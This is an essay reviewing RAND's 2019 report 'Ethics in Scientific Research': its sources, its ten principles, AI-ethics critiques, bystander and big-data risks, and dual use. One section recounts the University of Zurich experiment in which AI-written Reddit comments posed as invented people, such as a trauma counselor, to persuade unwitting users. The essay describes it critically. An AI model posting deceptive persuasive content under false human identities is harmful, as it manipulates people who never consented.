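# "Ethics in Scientific Research", the 2019 RAND report by Cortney Weinbaum and colleagues

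## How the study was commissioned and carried out

Research ethics is the set of principles for how scientists should treat the people and animals they study, their data, their colleagues and the public. In *Ethics in Scientific Research*, Weinbaum, Landree and colleagues (2019) tried to establish which of these principles hold across scientific disciplines and how they vary between countries. RAND, an American nonprofit that does policy research, published the report. The five authors read journal articles and professional codes of conduct, consulted experts, and identified ten principles that most disciplines share, including informed consent and integrity.

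Weinbaum and colleagues treated laws as belonging to a territory and ethical rules as expressing the values of a group, often a profession. A study can therefore be legal where it takes place and still breach the ethics of the researcher's field.

### The rules the authors started from

Much of modern research ethics began as a response to abuse. After the Second World War, Nazi doctors were tried at Nuremberg for experiments on prisoners, and in 1947 the judges set out the Nuremberg Code, which first requires that people consent voluntarily to any experiment on them. The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations formed after the war, issued an international code of medical ethics in 1949 and set up a standing ethics committee in 1952. In 1964 it adopted the Declaration of Helsinki, the first international set of principles for research on human subjects. (The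 report's summary gives the date as 1968, but its third chapter has the right year.) The Declaration covers consent, privacy, review by ethics committees, the publication of results and the protection of vulnerable groups. The association wrote it for physicians, but Weinbaum and colleagues found the same ideas in codes from disciplines far from medicine, and they treat it as a common foundation for researchers everywhere, including those in countries with few rules.

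The Tuskegee syphilis study is the report's main American example of what research ethics rules are meant to prevent. Between 1932 and 1972, the US Public Health Service followed Black men with syphilis and left the disease untreated, even though an effective treatment existed during the study. The authors count Tuskegee among the lapses that led researchers to create new safeguards.

In the United States, the everyday safeguard is the institutional review board (IRB), a committee with formal authority over research on human subjects. Researchers submit their plan to the board, along with consent forms and other documents participants will see. The board can approve the plan, require changes or reject it, and it reviews the study periodically after work begins.

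Weinbaum and colleagues used the 2013 version of the Declaration of Helsinki. The World Medical Association replaced it in October 2024 after thirty months of work, during which 110 partners commented on drafts, according to its *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki* (2024). Many of the changes concern the people under study. The association's *Revised Declaration of Helsinki adopted by the global medical community* (2024) lists more attention to vulnerability, community engagement and global justice, and a new request that researchers consider how the benefits, risks and burdens of research are distributed. CITI Program's *Key Changes in the 2024 Revision of the Declaration of Helsinki* highlights a new call for scientific integrity, with zero tolerance for misconduct. Parums (2024), in an editorial in *Medical Science Monitor*, names health emergencies and data privacy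 among the problems the revisers had in mind.

Jack Resneck Jr., who chaired the revision, said that the Declaration, previously addressed to the association's members, now calls on all individuals, teams and organizations involved in medical research. This change brings the Declaration closer to how Weinbaum and colleagues had already used it.

The two documents now use different terms, though. The Declaration's 2013 title referred to "human subjects". The World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) has "human participants" in its title, and its first paragraph extends that phrase to research on identifiable human material or data. Weinbaum and colleagues use "participant" for someone who takes an active part in a study and "subject" more broadly, so that it can include a person whose data researchers use without consent. A person who is only a subject in the RAND report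 may therefore count as a participant under the current Declaration.

### Weinbaum, IARPA and the two motives

Cortney Weinbaum, the first author, earned a degree in physics and began her career as an intelligence officer developing systems to collect radio-frequency and electromagnetic signals, according to *Cortney Weinbaum*, a profile by the Intelligence and National Security Alliance. At RAND she has mostly studied intelligence, space and emerging technologies.

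Weinbaum had written about the ethics of technology before. In July 2016 *The National Interest* ran her article on AI and the spy agencies, which RAND also carries as *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Intelligence Agencies* (2016). She argued that nobody in the US intelligence community was responsible for anticipating how a new algorithm might go wrong, and that the agencies had no guidelines for deciding when a system was too risky to build. She gave the example of a stock-trading algorithm that floods the market with buy orders, prompting rival algorithms to raise their prices, then sells at the higher price and cancels its orders, all in less than a second. She thought a hostile government in talks over a nuclear treaty could similarly manipulate the inputs to an intelligence system, so that American diplomats arrived with a false idea of what that government would accept.

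The Pentagon had a directive requiring that a human operator be able to intervene in an autonomous weapon system, but the intelligence community had no equivalent. Weinbaum doubted that copying the directive would be enough, because it would not settle whose judgment should prevail when a computer warns of an imminent attack and the human analyst disagrees. She proposed writing standards for assessing the risks of AI, deciding who carries out the assessments, and giving someone authority to oversee the programs.

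The 2019 study examines how research is conducted and leaves aside its later military or civilian uses, whereas the 2016 article was about what agencies do with the technology they build. The study was sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the intelligence community, which Weinbaum had criticized. She and her colleagues did the work in 2018 at RAND's National Defense Research Institute, a federally funded center whose sponsors include the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the defense intelligence agencies.

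Weinbaum and colleagues give two motives for the study. The first was to help researchers and funders in new fields, such as AI and neurotechnology, where ethical problems may come up that existing codes don't cover. The second was to help funders, including governments, encourage ethical research without unintentionally encouraging researchers to move their work to another jurisdiction. Strict rules at home do little for participants if the same experiment moves to a country with laxer ones, a practice known as ethics dumping.

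IARPA also had some say in the work while it was under way. In their acknowledgments, the authors thank its director and their project monitor for "course corrections whenever our project veered astray", but don't say what the corrections were. Conflict of interest is one of their own ten principles, and the first remedy in the literature they reviewed is disclosure. They named the sponsor in the preface and in the consent form that every interviewee received, but a reader cannot tell how far the sponsor influenced the scope. The authors credit the original vision to Jason Matheny, IARPA's former director. He became RAND's president in July 2022, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Jason Matheny*, but this was three years after publication and has no obvious bearing on the findings.

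### From 200 articles to 147 documents

Weinbaum and colleagues began by searching Scopus and Web of Science, two databases that record how often scholars cite an article, for the terms "ethic", "code of conduct" and "research". They merged the results, removed duplicates and ranked the remaining articles by number of citations, using the larger count where the databases disagreed. They then took the top 200. Each article they reviewed had more than 300 citations, and the most-cited had over 5,700.

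These search terms were imprecise and brought in papers on cognitive impairment, cost-effectiveness in health care and online marketing. After checking for relevance, the authors kept 103 articles. They then looked for codes of conduct from every discipline represented in those articles and found 44, for a total of 147 documents. In the body of the report they describe their material as the 200 most-cited articles on research ethics, which is an overstatement because almost half of those articles were not relevant. The total of 147 is not entirely certain either, because the methods appendix also refers to bibliographies of 91 articles and 40 codes, and the authors do not explain the difference.

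The RAND team then coded the documents, tagging passages by topic. The list of tags, or codebook, grew out of work by four graduate students at Syracuse University's Maxwell School. Nearly a year before the study had funding, the team had asked them to compare existing codes of conduct and pick out their common elements. The team adopted the students' framework and added topics as they arose. The published codebook has twenty headings, though the team later dropped or merged some of them. It found no discussion of "bribery" in the documents, possibly because writers deal with it under conflict of interest, and it folded "adherence to code" into a broader principle, professional discipline.

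All ten of the final principles appear as headings in the codebook. The authors may therefore have used the reading more to sort and trim an existing list than to discover principles, but this is hard to know because they do not mark which headings came from the students. They also give no measure of how often two people tagging the same passage would have agreed. They regard ethics codes as authoritative statements of a profession's rules and articles as research and commentary, but they count the two together when reporting how many documents mention each topic.

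Coding the 147 documents showed that they had little on history, regional differences or recent developments, so the authors ran further searches and added government reports, treaties, news coverage and newer journal articles. They also held 15 interviews and consultations, using nine questions about how codes originate, what leads to revisions and who enforces them. The interviewees included the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, the European Commission's head of research ethics and integrity, and a professor of medical ethics at Peking University. RAND's institutional review board reviewed the interview plan and classed the project as not involving human subjects. The authors write that they agreed not to quote anyone, but they do quote one unnamed interviewee on the collection of genetic data without consent.

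### Which fields the sample represents

In their appendix Weinbaum and colleagues break the documents down by discipline. The table below lists the largest groups first.

| Field | All documents | Journal articles | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, veterinary science and biology | 78 | 60 | 18 |
| General or cross-disciplinary science | 17 | 15 | 2 |
| Social science | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Engineering | 10 | 7 | 3 |
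| Business management | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computer and information science | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Physical sciences, including astronomy | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Ecology and environmental science | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Psychology and psychiatry | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Mathematics and statistics | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Medicine, veterinary science and biology account for 78 of the 147 documents, a little over half, and an even larger share of the articles. This is partly because bioethics is an established field on which other disciplines have modelled their own ethics. The study also applied the same threshold of 300 citations to every discipline, which favors very large fields such as medicine, where more authors cite one another. An article that everyone in a small field has read may never reach that threshold.

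The imbalance matters most for computing, which has only seven documents even though AI was one of the fields the authors hoped to help. The true figure may be slightly higher, since the table counts one code of conduct while the bibliography lists two editions of the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (the main American society of computer scientists) and one from its British counterpart, but two more documents would make little difference. The authors remark that computer science and statistics lack a comprehensive literature on beneficence, the duty to protect participants' welfare and seek benefits that outweigh the risks, and they expect that newer writing has filled the gap or could do so. Because of how they chose the documents, they could not have known whether this literature was missing or their sample had left it out.

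Selecting articles by citation count also puts new subjects at a disadvantage. The authors acknowledge that citations are a lagging indicator, and 82 of the 103 articles they selected appeared before 2010. They add that scholars may cite an article often because they dispute it or because its topic was in fashion. The ten principles are therefore best read as a record of what had become settled, mostly in medicine, by about the end of the 2000s. The codes of conduct offset some of this lag, since 23 of the 44 date from the 2010s. In the chapter on emerging topics, one of the main sources on risks to bystanders came out in 2018 and could hardly have collected 300 citations by the time of the search. The authors found such material through supplementary searches and conversations, and included it on their own judgment.

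The evidence is weakest on differences between countries. Weinbaum and colleagues found far less discussion of research ethics outside the United States than within it, and they say that their country comparisons rest largely on the interviews and are limited to what the interviewees thought. Of the fourteen interviewees they name, three held posts outside the United States, in France, at the European Commission and in China. None held a post in India, Russia or Africa, all of which the study set out to cover or discuss. A claim can rest on a single interview, which is the only source given for the statement that some European countries treat a dead person as a human subject for a year after death, while the United States does not. The interviewee may well be right, but a funder considering where researchers might move their work would need to check the claim against the law of the country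 concerned.

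## Ten ethical principles and whether they carry over to new sciences

The table below lists each of the ten principles, the part of research it governs, and how many of the 147 documents Weinbaum and colleagues tagged with it.

| Principle | What researchers should do | Governs | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to society | Contribute to the well-being of society | The inquiry itself | 36 |
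| Conflict of interest | Minimize financial and other influences that could bias results | Researchers' conduct | 33 |
| Integrity | Report honestly and fully, without inventing, falsifying or omitting data | Researchers' conduct | 51 |
| Professional competence | Do only work they are qualified for, keep up their skills and choose sound methods | Researchers' conduct | 61 |
| Professional discipline | Behave ethically and help other researchers do the same | Researchers' conduct | 28 |
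| Nondiscrimination | Avoid directing the benefits of research to some groups and away from others | Conduct and treatment of participants | 27 |
| Beneficence | Keep participants' welfare in mind and seek benefits that outweigh the risks | Treatment of participants | 63 |
| Informed consent | Obtain voluntary agreement from people who understand the research and its risks | Treatment of participants | 42 |
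| Nonexploitation | Take no unfair advantage of participants | Treatment of participants | 22 |
| Privacy and confidentiality | Let participants control access to their information and bodies, and protect what they share | Treatment of participants | 39 |

Several of these principles cover more than their names suggest. Professional competence includes using statistics correctly. Weinbaum and colleagues quote the statistician Douglas Altman, who compared researchers who use the wrong techniques to doctors who give the wrong treatment. Integrity includes publishing negative results, because journals favor positive ones, which gives readers a false picture. Beneficence requires weighing risks against benefits, but payments, free medical exams and free vaccines do not count as benefits, because a sponsor could otherwise make almost any risk look acceptable by paying more.

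Informed consent is among the best defined of the ten principles. Researchers must explain the study in language the participant understands, and the participant must agree freely and can withdraw at any time. Only adults capable of an informed decision can consent for themselves. One remaining dispute is over pregnant women, whom US regulations list as a vulnerable population along with children and prisoners. Critics object that this listing implies pregnant women cannot make an informed decision and deprives them of the benefits of medical research.

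### Which principles a new field needs

The right-hand side of the table reflects the report's three categories: the inquiry itself, the conduct of researchers and the treatment of participants. Researchers in a new field can use these categories to work out which principles apply, starting with whether their work involves participants. If it does not, six principles apply: duty to society, conflict of interest, integrity, nondiscrimination, professional competence and professional discipline. If it does, they add beneficence, informed consent, nonexploitation, and privacy and confidentiality. Nondiscrimination then also covers how they select and treat participants.

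For example, only the six principles apply to a computer scientist who proves a theorem about a learning algorithm, but all ten apply if she then pays two hundred people to converse with a program built on that algorithm. The procedure depends on what a study involves, regardless of which department runs it, so it can be applied to a field that did not exist in 2019.

The four added principles do not always apply together. The authors extend beneficence to animals, which cannot consent, and confidentiality to trade secrets, which an engineer may have to keep without studying people. They also hold that researchers who only analyze people's data owe those people beneficence, even though such a study may have no participants as the report defines them.

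### Why consent is not enough

Weinbaum and colleagues hold that consent cannot replace beneficence or duty to society. In their view, researchers must never ask people to join a study that would harm them or would not benefit society, even if those people are adults who understand the risks and would agree to take part.

In one table, the authors state that a participant cannot consent to research that "may cause harm". Taken literally, this would rule out almost any trial of a new drug. Elsewhere they accept some risk if the potential benefits outweigh it. The more workable version of the rule is that consent cannot justify a study whose risks are greater than its benefits.

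It is also unclear who weighs a study's benefits against its risks. The authors write in their discussion of beneficence that participants do this when they decide whether to consent. If only participants did, consent would replace beneficence after all. The passages are consistent only if researchers and their review board first decide whether a study is good enough to offer, and participants then decide whether to accept. The authors imply this order when they write that nobody should be asked to consent to a study with too little benefit.

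Weinbaum and colleagues illustrate a conflict between consent and beneficence with the example of a terminally ill patient who wants an unapproved drug. American patients used to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviewed the existing data, some of it unpublished, and approved more than 99 percent of requests between 2010 and 2015. The Right to Try Act of 2017 lets patients seek the same drugs without going through the agency. The report cites a *New England Journal of Medicine* article by Joffe and Lynch, who warned that early access may be more likely to harm very sick patients than to help them, because many promising drugs turn out to be unsafe or ineffective.

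Both sides can cite the FDA's approval rate. Supporters of the law can say that patients lost little protection, since the FDA turned almost nobody away. Opponents can reply that the FDA was therefore not the obstacle, and that the law removed a safety check for little gain. The example is also imperfect, because the patient wants treatment and may not be taking part in a study at all. A dying patient with no other options could reasonably decide that an uncertain drug is worth the risk, and the dispute is then mainly over who is entitled to make that decision.

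The limit on consent is easier to defend in the report's other example, a couple who want to edit a gene in their embryo to protect their child from a disease. Nobody knows how the change would affect the child's descendants. A dying patient mostly risks their own life, but the couple would be taking a risk on behalf of people who do not yet exist. However well informed the parents are, they can't consent for everyone who might be harmed. The report describes this as a conflict between consent and duty to society. The problem was already a practical one when the report was written. It mentions a researcher in China whose claim that embryos he had edited led to live births caused outrage there and abroad.

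Weinbaum and colleagues require a study to satisfy both beneficence and duty to society, so benefits to society do not excuse harm to participants. They add that cultures differ in how they balance the interests of the individual and the community. Scientists still argue about whether to use data from Nazi experiments, and one researcher counted more than fifty uses or citations of such data by 2010.

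### The case that the principles carry over

Weinbaum and colleagues conclude that their principles "will remain relevant in uncharted scientific territories". Their best argument is that the disciplines they examined rarely contradict one another. They found differences of emphasis on duty to society but no conflicts. They attribute the differences on professional competence to problems that arise in only one field, or to points other fields would probably accept but have not yet addressed. Ethnobiologists, for instance, must conduct research in the local language, a rule the authors found in no other field.

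They can also point to principles that have already spread beyond medicine, such as those in the Declaration of Helsinki. The first two principles in the Association for Computing Machinery's 2018 code are to contribute to society and human well-being and to avoid harm, although computer scientists had only recently begun to accept that their work affects human subjects. When researchers in a new field start to study people, they will face many problems that are familiar in older fields. For example, pressuring a volunteer is wrong for much the same reasons whether the experiment tests a drug or a chatbot.

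Weinbaum and colleagues call codes of ethics necessary but insufficient. They also say that the large data sets used to train AI may require new ways of protecting people who never agreed to take part.

The report's counts support the argument less than one might expect, because none of the ten principles appears in even half of the documents. Beneficence is the most common, appearing in 63 of 147 (43 percent), followed by professional competence in 61. Informed consent appears in 42 (29 percent) and nonexploitation in 22 (15 percent). The figure for beneficence may be too high for this purpose, since the team used the same tag for avoiding harm to animals and ecosystems. The figure for professional discipline is probably too low, because the team later merged it with "adherence to code", which they had tagged in 37 documents. Even if no document carried both tags, the combined total would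 be 65, still less than half.

Weinbaum and colleagues explain that disciplines without human or animal subjects often omit the principles that protect such subjects. This is surely true of mathematics and the physical sciences, but only seven of the documents come from those fields, while 78 come from medicine, veterinary science and biology. Even if all 42 documents that discuss informed consent were among those 78, the other 36 would not discuss it. At least 56 of the 78 do not discuss nonexploitation.

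The explanation also can't account for gaps in the six principles that apply without participants. Duty to society is meant to hold in every field, yet only 36 documents, about a quarter of the total, are tagged with it. The authors also write that every professional society they studied tells its members to serve the public. If so, all 44 codes they collected should carry the tag, unless some came from other kinds of organization or the team applied the tag narrowly.

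A better explanation is that most of the documents are journal articles, which were not meant to list principles. Someone writing about sample sizes has no reason to bring up consent. An omission from a code of conduct means more, because a profession writes a code to set out its members' duties. The counts combine articles with codes and do not separate the fields, so they cannot show whether the fields share principles. The claim that they do depends on Weinbaum and colleagues' reading of the texts.

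### Objections from AI

The strongest doubts about whether general principles carry over have come from AI research. In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023), who works at Google DeepMind, argues that the field needs its own guidelines. He used a language model to check papers from two major AI conferences, NeurIPS (2021–2022) and AAAI (2021–2023), and found that about 9 percent had collected original data from people. Of those at NeurIPS, 53.6 percent reported an independent ethical review and 43.8 percent reported obtaining consent. At AAAI, the figures were 9.9 and 2.6 percent.

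McKee calls the analysis exploratory, and some researchers may have obtained consent without mentioning it. Still, many AI researchers seem to either ignore or not report practices that are standard in psychology. This does not show that those practices are wrong for AI. Both conferences publish AI research, so the large gap between them is probably due more to local habits and reporting requirements than to the subject itself.

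McKee argues for separate guidelines because of three features of the field. One is its use of crowdworkers, whom developers pay online to label data. The Association for Computational Linguistics distinguishes these annotators from human subjects in its checklist for responsible research, while other scholars regard labeling as participation that creates ethical duties. This disagreement is a problem for the RAND procedure, in which researchers first decide whether a study has participants. Two laboratories doing identical work could decide differently, and one would then apply six principles while the other applied ten.

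Another feature is the role of companies, which have commercial interests in the results and far more money and legal expertise than the people they study. A company may ask participants to sign a confidentiality agreement, and participants intimidated by the wording may not report a harm even if the agreement allows it. The third feature is participatory design, a tradition of giving affected people a say in what developers build. Most experimental psychologists don't see sharing power this way as part of their job.

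McKee's proposed framework is less separate than this argument suggests. Its four principles are autonomy, beneficence, justice and accountability. The first three come from the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Belmont Report* (1978), a general statement on research with human subjects, written in response to Tuskegee and other abuses. Accountability, the duty to explain one's research and answer for its consequences, overlaps with integrity and professional discipline on the RAND list. Weinbaum and colleagues also want affected communities to help shape research, which partly covers participatory design.

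The RAND report and McKee differ more clearly on pay. The report treats payment mainly as a threat to free consent and excludes it from beneficence. McKee treats fair pay as a requirement of beneficence and cites a study in which the median worker on a popular online platform earned $2 an hour, but also warns against excessive payments for risky studies. A researcher could use the RAND principle of nonexploitation to object to low pay, but the report discusses that principle mostly in relation to medical trials and vulnerable populations. On pay, guidelines written for AI add something to older ones, even though the two share most of their principles.

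Another objection is that people can agree on a principle's name without agreeing on its meaning. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) examined 84 sets of principles or guidelines for AI and found eleven broad principles, none of which appeared in every document. Five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). This is more agreement than the RAND counts show, probably because all 84 documents were written to give ethical guidance.

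Jobin and colleagues found disagreement about what the principles behind these labels mean, why they matter, whom they concern and how to put them into practice. Beneficence appears in 41 documents, but few define it. Some companies write about benefits to customers, while other organizations mention society, humanity or "all sentient creatures". None of these matches the RAND definition, which concerns the welfare of research participants. Benefiting humanity is closer to what Weinbaum and colleagues call duty to society. Principles can also conflict, as when developers want larger and more varied data sets to reduce bias but also promise people more control over their data.

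In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, the Oxford ethicist Mittelstadt (2019) doubts that principles would work in AI even if everyone endorsed the same list. He observed that AI codes had begun to resemble medical ethics, but that AI development lacked four things that made principles effective in medicine. First, doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health and have a fiduciary duty to put patients' interests first, whereas developers in private companies owe their main duty to shareholders. Second, medicine has a long professional history, in which past failures led to specific rules. Third, its ethics committees and professional boards have experience applying principles to difficult cases. Fourth, a negligent doctor can lose the license to practice, while a software engineer expelled from a professional society can usually keep working.

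Mittelstadt also explains that agreement comes easily because words such as "fairness" and "dignity" are what philosophers call essentially contested concepts, which people can use sincerely while disagreeing about what they require. A committee can endorse fairness without settling which kind it means. Developers then have to turn the principle into a norm and the norm into a technical requirement, and they have to justify each step separately because the original agreement did not cover those choices. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) accepts the comparison with medicine but adds that there may be nobody to impose the resulting standards on.

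Some of this criticism concerns a different subject from the RAND report, which is about the conduct of research. Mittelstadt is mainly concerned with how companies develop and deploy AI, and only one of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues collected was addressed specifically to researchers. When a university laboratory tests a chatbot on volunteers, they are in roughly the same position as patients in a trial, and a review board can turn a general principle into conditions for that study. Mittelstadt's objections apply more strongly to research inside companies, where commercial interests are greater and participants may have less protection.

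Defenders of general principles can also reply that they never expected principles to settle every case. The commission that wrote the Belmont Report for the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare acknowledged that its principles could not always resolve particular problems "beyond dispute" and offered them as a framework for analysis. Mittelstadt also wants to keep principles. He proposes studying real AI systems to build up precedents, licensing the developers of high-risk systems and holding organizations responsible as well as individuals. Several of these measures would create institutions for AI like those in medicine. His disagreement with Weinbaum and colleagues is therefore mostly about how much work remains once a field has chosen its principles. He has the better case on this point, because the RAND procedure only helps a field choose them.

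Better evidence could settle part of the dispute. Counting the principles in codes of conduct alone, field by field, would show whether the fields share all ten. To test McKee's claim, researchers could give review boards the same set of AI studies, with some boards using general principles and others using guidelines written for AI, and compare the problems they identify. If both groups found the same problems, there would be little need for a separate framework. To test Mittelstadt's comparison, researchers could ask AI developers and medical researchers to each turn an agreed principle into rules for a specific case. If he is right, the developers' rules would differ from one another much more than the medical researchers' would.

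## People outside the study, and what results are later used for

Research can affect people who did not take part in it, and others may later use its results in ways the researchers did not plan. Weinbaum and colleagues discuss people outside a study in their chapter on emerging topics, under the headings of bystander risk and big data. They deliberately leave out later uses of results.

### Bystanders

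The report's main example of risk to bystanders comes from an expert panel that considered whether researchers could ethically infect healthy volunteers with the Zika virus, which can cause severe birth defects. Several panel members described the problem in *Science* in 2018. A volunteer could understand the risks, consent to infection and then pass the virus to a partner during sex. If the partner became pregnant, the virus could reach the fetus.

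The volunteer cannot consent for a partner or a fetus. Weinbaum and colleagues write that such bystanders would bear the risk without any of the benefits or a chance to refuse. Researchers could reduce the risk by keeping volunteers in a clinic until they can no longer infect anyone, and they could also ask partners to consent. But a fetus cannot consent, and may not exist when the trial starts, so the trial has to be safe enough to go ahead without its consent.

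Genetic research raises a similar problem for relatives. Because families share much of their DNA, people who refuse genetic testing have worried about what happens when a relative agrees to it. In the United States, a 2008 law stops employers and health insurers from using genetic information against a person, but does not cover other kinds of insurance. Police have also made arrests using genetic material that people gave for reasons unrelated to research. Limiting how others may use the data, as the 2008 law does, is more practical than asking every relative for consent, which would let any one of them stop a person from joining a study of their own body.

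Researchers who test drones and driverless cars outside a closed site can't predict who will be nearby. These machines navigate with cameras and sometimes microphones, so they record bystanders and could also injure them.

It isn't obvious which of the report's ten principles protects bystanders. The report defines beneficence in terms of the participant's welfare. Duty to society concerns the public as a whole, so a large public benefit might seem to justify harm to a few people. Weinbaum and colleagues say that researchers should consider the "secondary effects" of their work, and they quote the American Psychological Association's code, under which psychologists should safeguard the welfare of "other affected persons". The simplest fix would be to extend beneficence to everyone a study foreseeably puts at risk. Review boards would then weigh the risk to bystanders separately, and would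 have reason to be stricter about that risk, since volunteers have at least accepted the danger.

### Why big data strains consent

Most people in a very large data set are in much the same position as bystanders. Researchers used to protect them by removing their names, but this works less well once someone can combine the data with other sources to identify them, a process called re-identification.

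Researchers also increasingly use data that somebody else collected for another purpose, such as card payments, phone locations or camera footage. The people whose data is used may have accepted a company's terms of service, but they usually had to in order to use the service, and no ethics committee was involved. Weinbaum and colleagues give the example of people who pay a company to sequence their DNA without expecting to contribute to research. As of December 2018, these customers could keep their data out of public research but not out of the company's own research.

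Analysts can also create new information about a person. A lender can calculate a sensitive credit score from inputs that were not sensitive, and shopping habits can reveal which demographic group someone belongs to. Researchers can use a person's social media connections to learn things that person never disclosed.

AI training combines these problems, because developers need huge data sets and cannot easily ask everyone whose words or pictures are in them. Weinbaum and colleagues do not propose a method for protecting these people, but they extend beneficence to public social media data and quote a source that forbids analysis "for frivolous or nefarious purposes". That standard is easy to meet, since almost any developer can name some benefit.

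"Ethics in Scientific Research" also lists four conditions under which researchers may disclose personal information without consent: the information is important, consent is difficult or impossible to obtain, a reasonable person would be unlikely to object, and the person's identity stays protected. Re-identification undermines the last condition, because researchers cannot know what other data someone will later combine with theirs.

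One response is to keep insisting on consent in advance, so that people can refuse before their data is used. Nobody can recall a data set once it leaks, and someone turned down for a loan may never learn that their shopping habits were the reason. Consent also leaves the decision with the person affected, whereas researchers who assess the harms of their own project have an interest in finding few. People may also reasonably object to a use of their data that does them no harm.

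Weinbaum and colleagues also describe a proposal, citing a 2014 report by the White House's science advisers, to focus less on consent and more on the harms that follow. Asking for consent is impractical where cameras and sensors record everyone in range. Even when researchers can ask, people can't give informed consent to a use that nobody has thought of yet. One person's consent also doesn't protect friends or relatives if the data reveal something about them. Limits on what anyone may do with the results protect all of these people, including those who agreed without reading the terms.

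"Ethics in Scientific Research" does not choose between these positions. Controlling harm seems the better approach for data that already exist about millions of people, because asking for their consent would usually produce consent in name only. That approach is much less convincing when researchers plan to intervene in the lives of people they could ask first.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

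In late April 2025, the moderators of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions for others to argue against, announced that University of Zurich researchers had secretly experimented on its users. The researchers had posted AI-written comments as if they came from people, more than a thousand of them according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Some were written in the voices of invented characters, such as a trauma counselor, a survivor of sexual assault and a Black opponent of the Black Lives Matter movement.

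The researchers wanted to know whether AI could change people's minds on contentious topics. They estimated, in a draft described by iAfrica, that the AI comments were three to six times more persuasive than human ones, based on how often users marked their view as changed. They also reported that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. In their instructions, they falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data.

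A university spokeswoman told The Washington Post (2025) that a faculty ethics committee had reviewed the project, which studied whether AI could reduce polarization in political discussion. According to Swissinfo, the researchers submitted it in April 2024 as four studies, only one of which used AI bots. In 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university said the committee had warned the researchers that this study would be "exceptionally challenging" and had recommended changes, but that its decisions were not legally binding.

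Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that when the experiment became public, the university stood by the approval but warned the principal investigator. The researchers decided not to publish their results. Reddit banned the accounts and prepared formal legal demands. Its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", according to Retraction Watch.

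The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but defended the study. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* quotes their email to the moderators, which argued that the topic was important enough to justify the experiment "even if it meant disobeying the rules". The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports that they thought the benefits outweighed the risks, while the moderators called the study psychological manipulation.

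The researchers' defence has some merit. People who use AI to manipulate a forum will not ask permission, so a study of unsuspecting users measures the danger more realistically than a study of volunteers who are on their guard. But this defence appeals to duty to society, and under the RAND principles a study that benefits society still needs consent.

The report's discussion of integrity allows researchers to deceive people if there is no reasonable alternative and the deception causes no pain or emotional distress. They must still inform participants accurately of the risks, debrief them afterwards and let them withdraw their data. The Zurich researchers did not tell users of any risk beforehand. As an alternative, they could have asked users to agree to see unlabeled AI comments at some point over the following months, which would have preserved most of the surprise. Distress was also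 foreseeable, since a real survivor of sexual assault might have confided in the invented one.

The experiment therefore engages informed consent, integrity and beneficence most directly, and the researchers' defence of it engages duty to society. If the researchers used people's data as their instructions to the models imply, the experiment also engages privacy. The report's procedure for choosing principles handles this case badly. The Reddit users took an active part by arguing with the bots, which would make them participants, but they didn't know they were in a study. If researchers can class them as mere subjects because nobody asked them, researchers can avoid the principle of informed consent by not asking. It would be better to count anyone on whom researchers deliberately intervene as a participant. The forum's other readers and the groups the bots impersonated would then be bystanders.

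Consent in advance is the better safeguard for a study like this one. Even if no user suffered lasting harm, the researchers knew whom they were approaching and could have asked. The problem was also familiar. Swissinfo compares the case to an experiment in which Facebook covertly altered thousands of newsfeeds to see how users' moods changed. Facebook drew criticism for the experiment in 2014 and later admitted it had gone about it the wrong way.

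### The decision to leave out dual use

The Zurich findings could help platforms detect AI persuasion or help propagandists practice it. Dual-use research can serve both helpful and harmful ends, or both civilian and military ones. Weinbaum and colleagues excluded it because they wanted lessons that would hold for fields such as AI and neurotechnology whether the results were later used to help people with disabilities or to make warfare more severe. They reasoned that it might not be clear how a result will be used until long after the research ends.

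This reason is sensible but incomplete. Many scientists cannot foresee what others will do with their results, and it would be unfair to call a careful study unethical because of an application that appeared thirty years later. A review board that had to guess at every future use might also block a lot of valuable work.

But researchers can foresee some uses, and the report's principles depend on that foresight. The principle of duty to society requires research to benefit society, and the benefit usually comes from what people do with the results. The embryo-editing example also depends on effects on descendants, which are consequences of using a technique. It would be odd to count foreseeable benefits in a study's favor and ignore foreseeable harms.

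Weinbaum and colleagues cite several codes that directly address how research is used. In its 2005 code, the American Society for Microbiology tells members to discourage any use of microbiology against human welfare, including its use for biological weapons. The International Sociological Association asks sociologists not to help fulfill undemocratic or discriminatory aims.

The Uppsala Code, which a group in Sweden developed in the early 1980s, addresses the later use of research most broadly. It grew out of discussions at the Pugwash conferences, where scientists consider how to reduce the threat of weapons of mass destruction. Under the code, scientists should think about the possible consequences of their work and avoid research that could support war or oppression. They should stop any work of their own that they find unethical, and they also have a "duty to inform". The code's developers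 treated these decisions as matters of individual conscience, which limits what it can achieve because an employer can often replace a scientist who refuses.

Weinbaum and colleagues say they are interested in how scientists design, conduct and disseminate research, independent of its use. Design and conduct can often be judged without considering use, but a decision about whether to publish often can't, because the main reason to hold back a finding is what somebody might do with it.

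### Weaknesses in cryptography

For example, in a December 2026 joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were mathematical and had always existed. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods. They are also adding safeguards so that their models do not help people develop new attacks.

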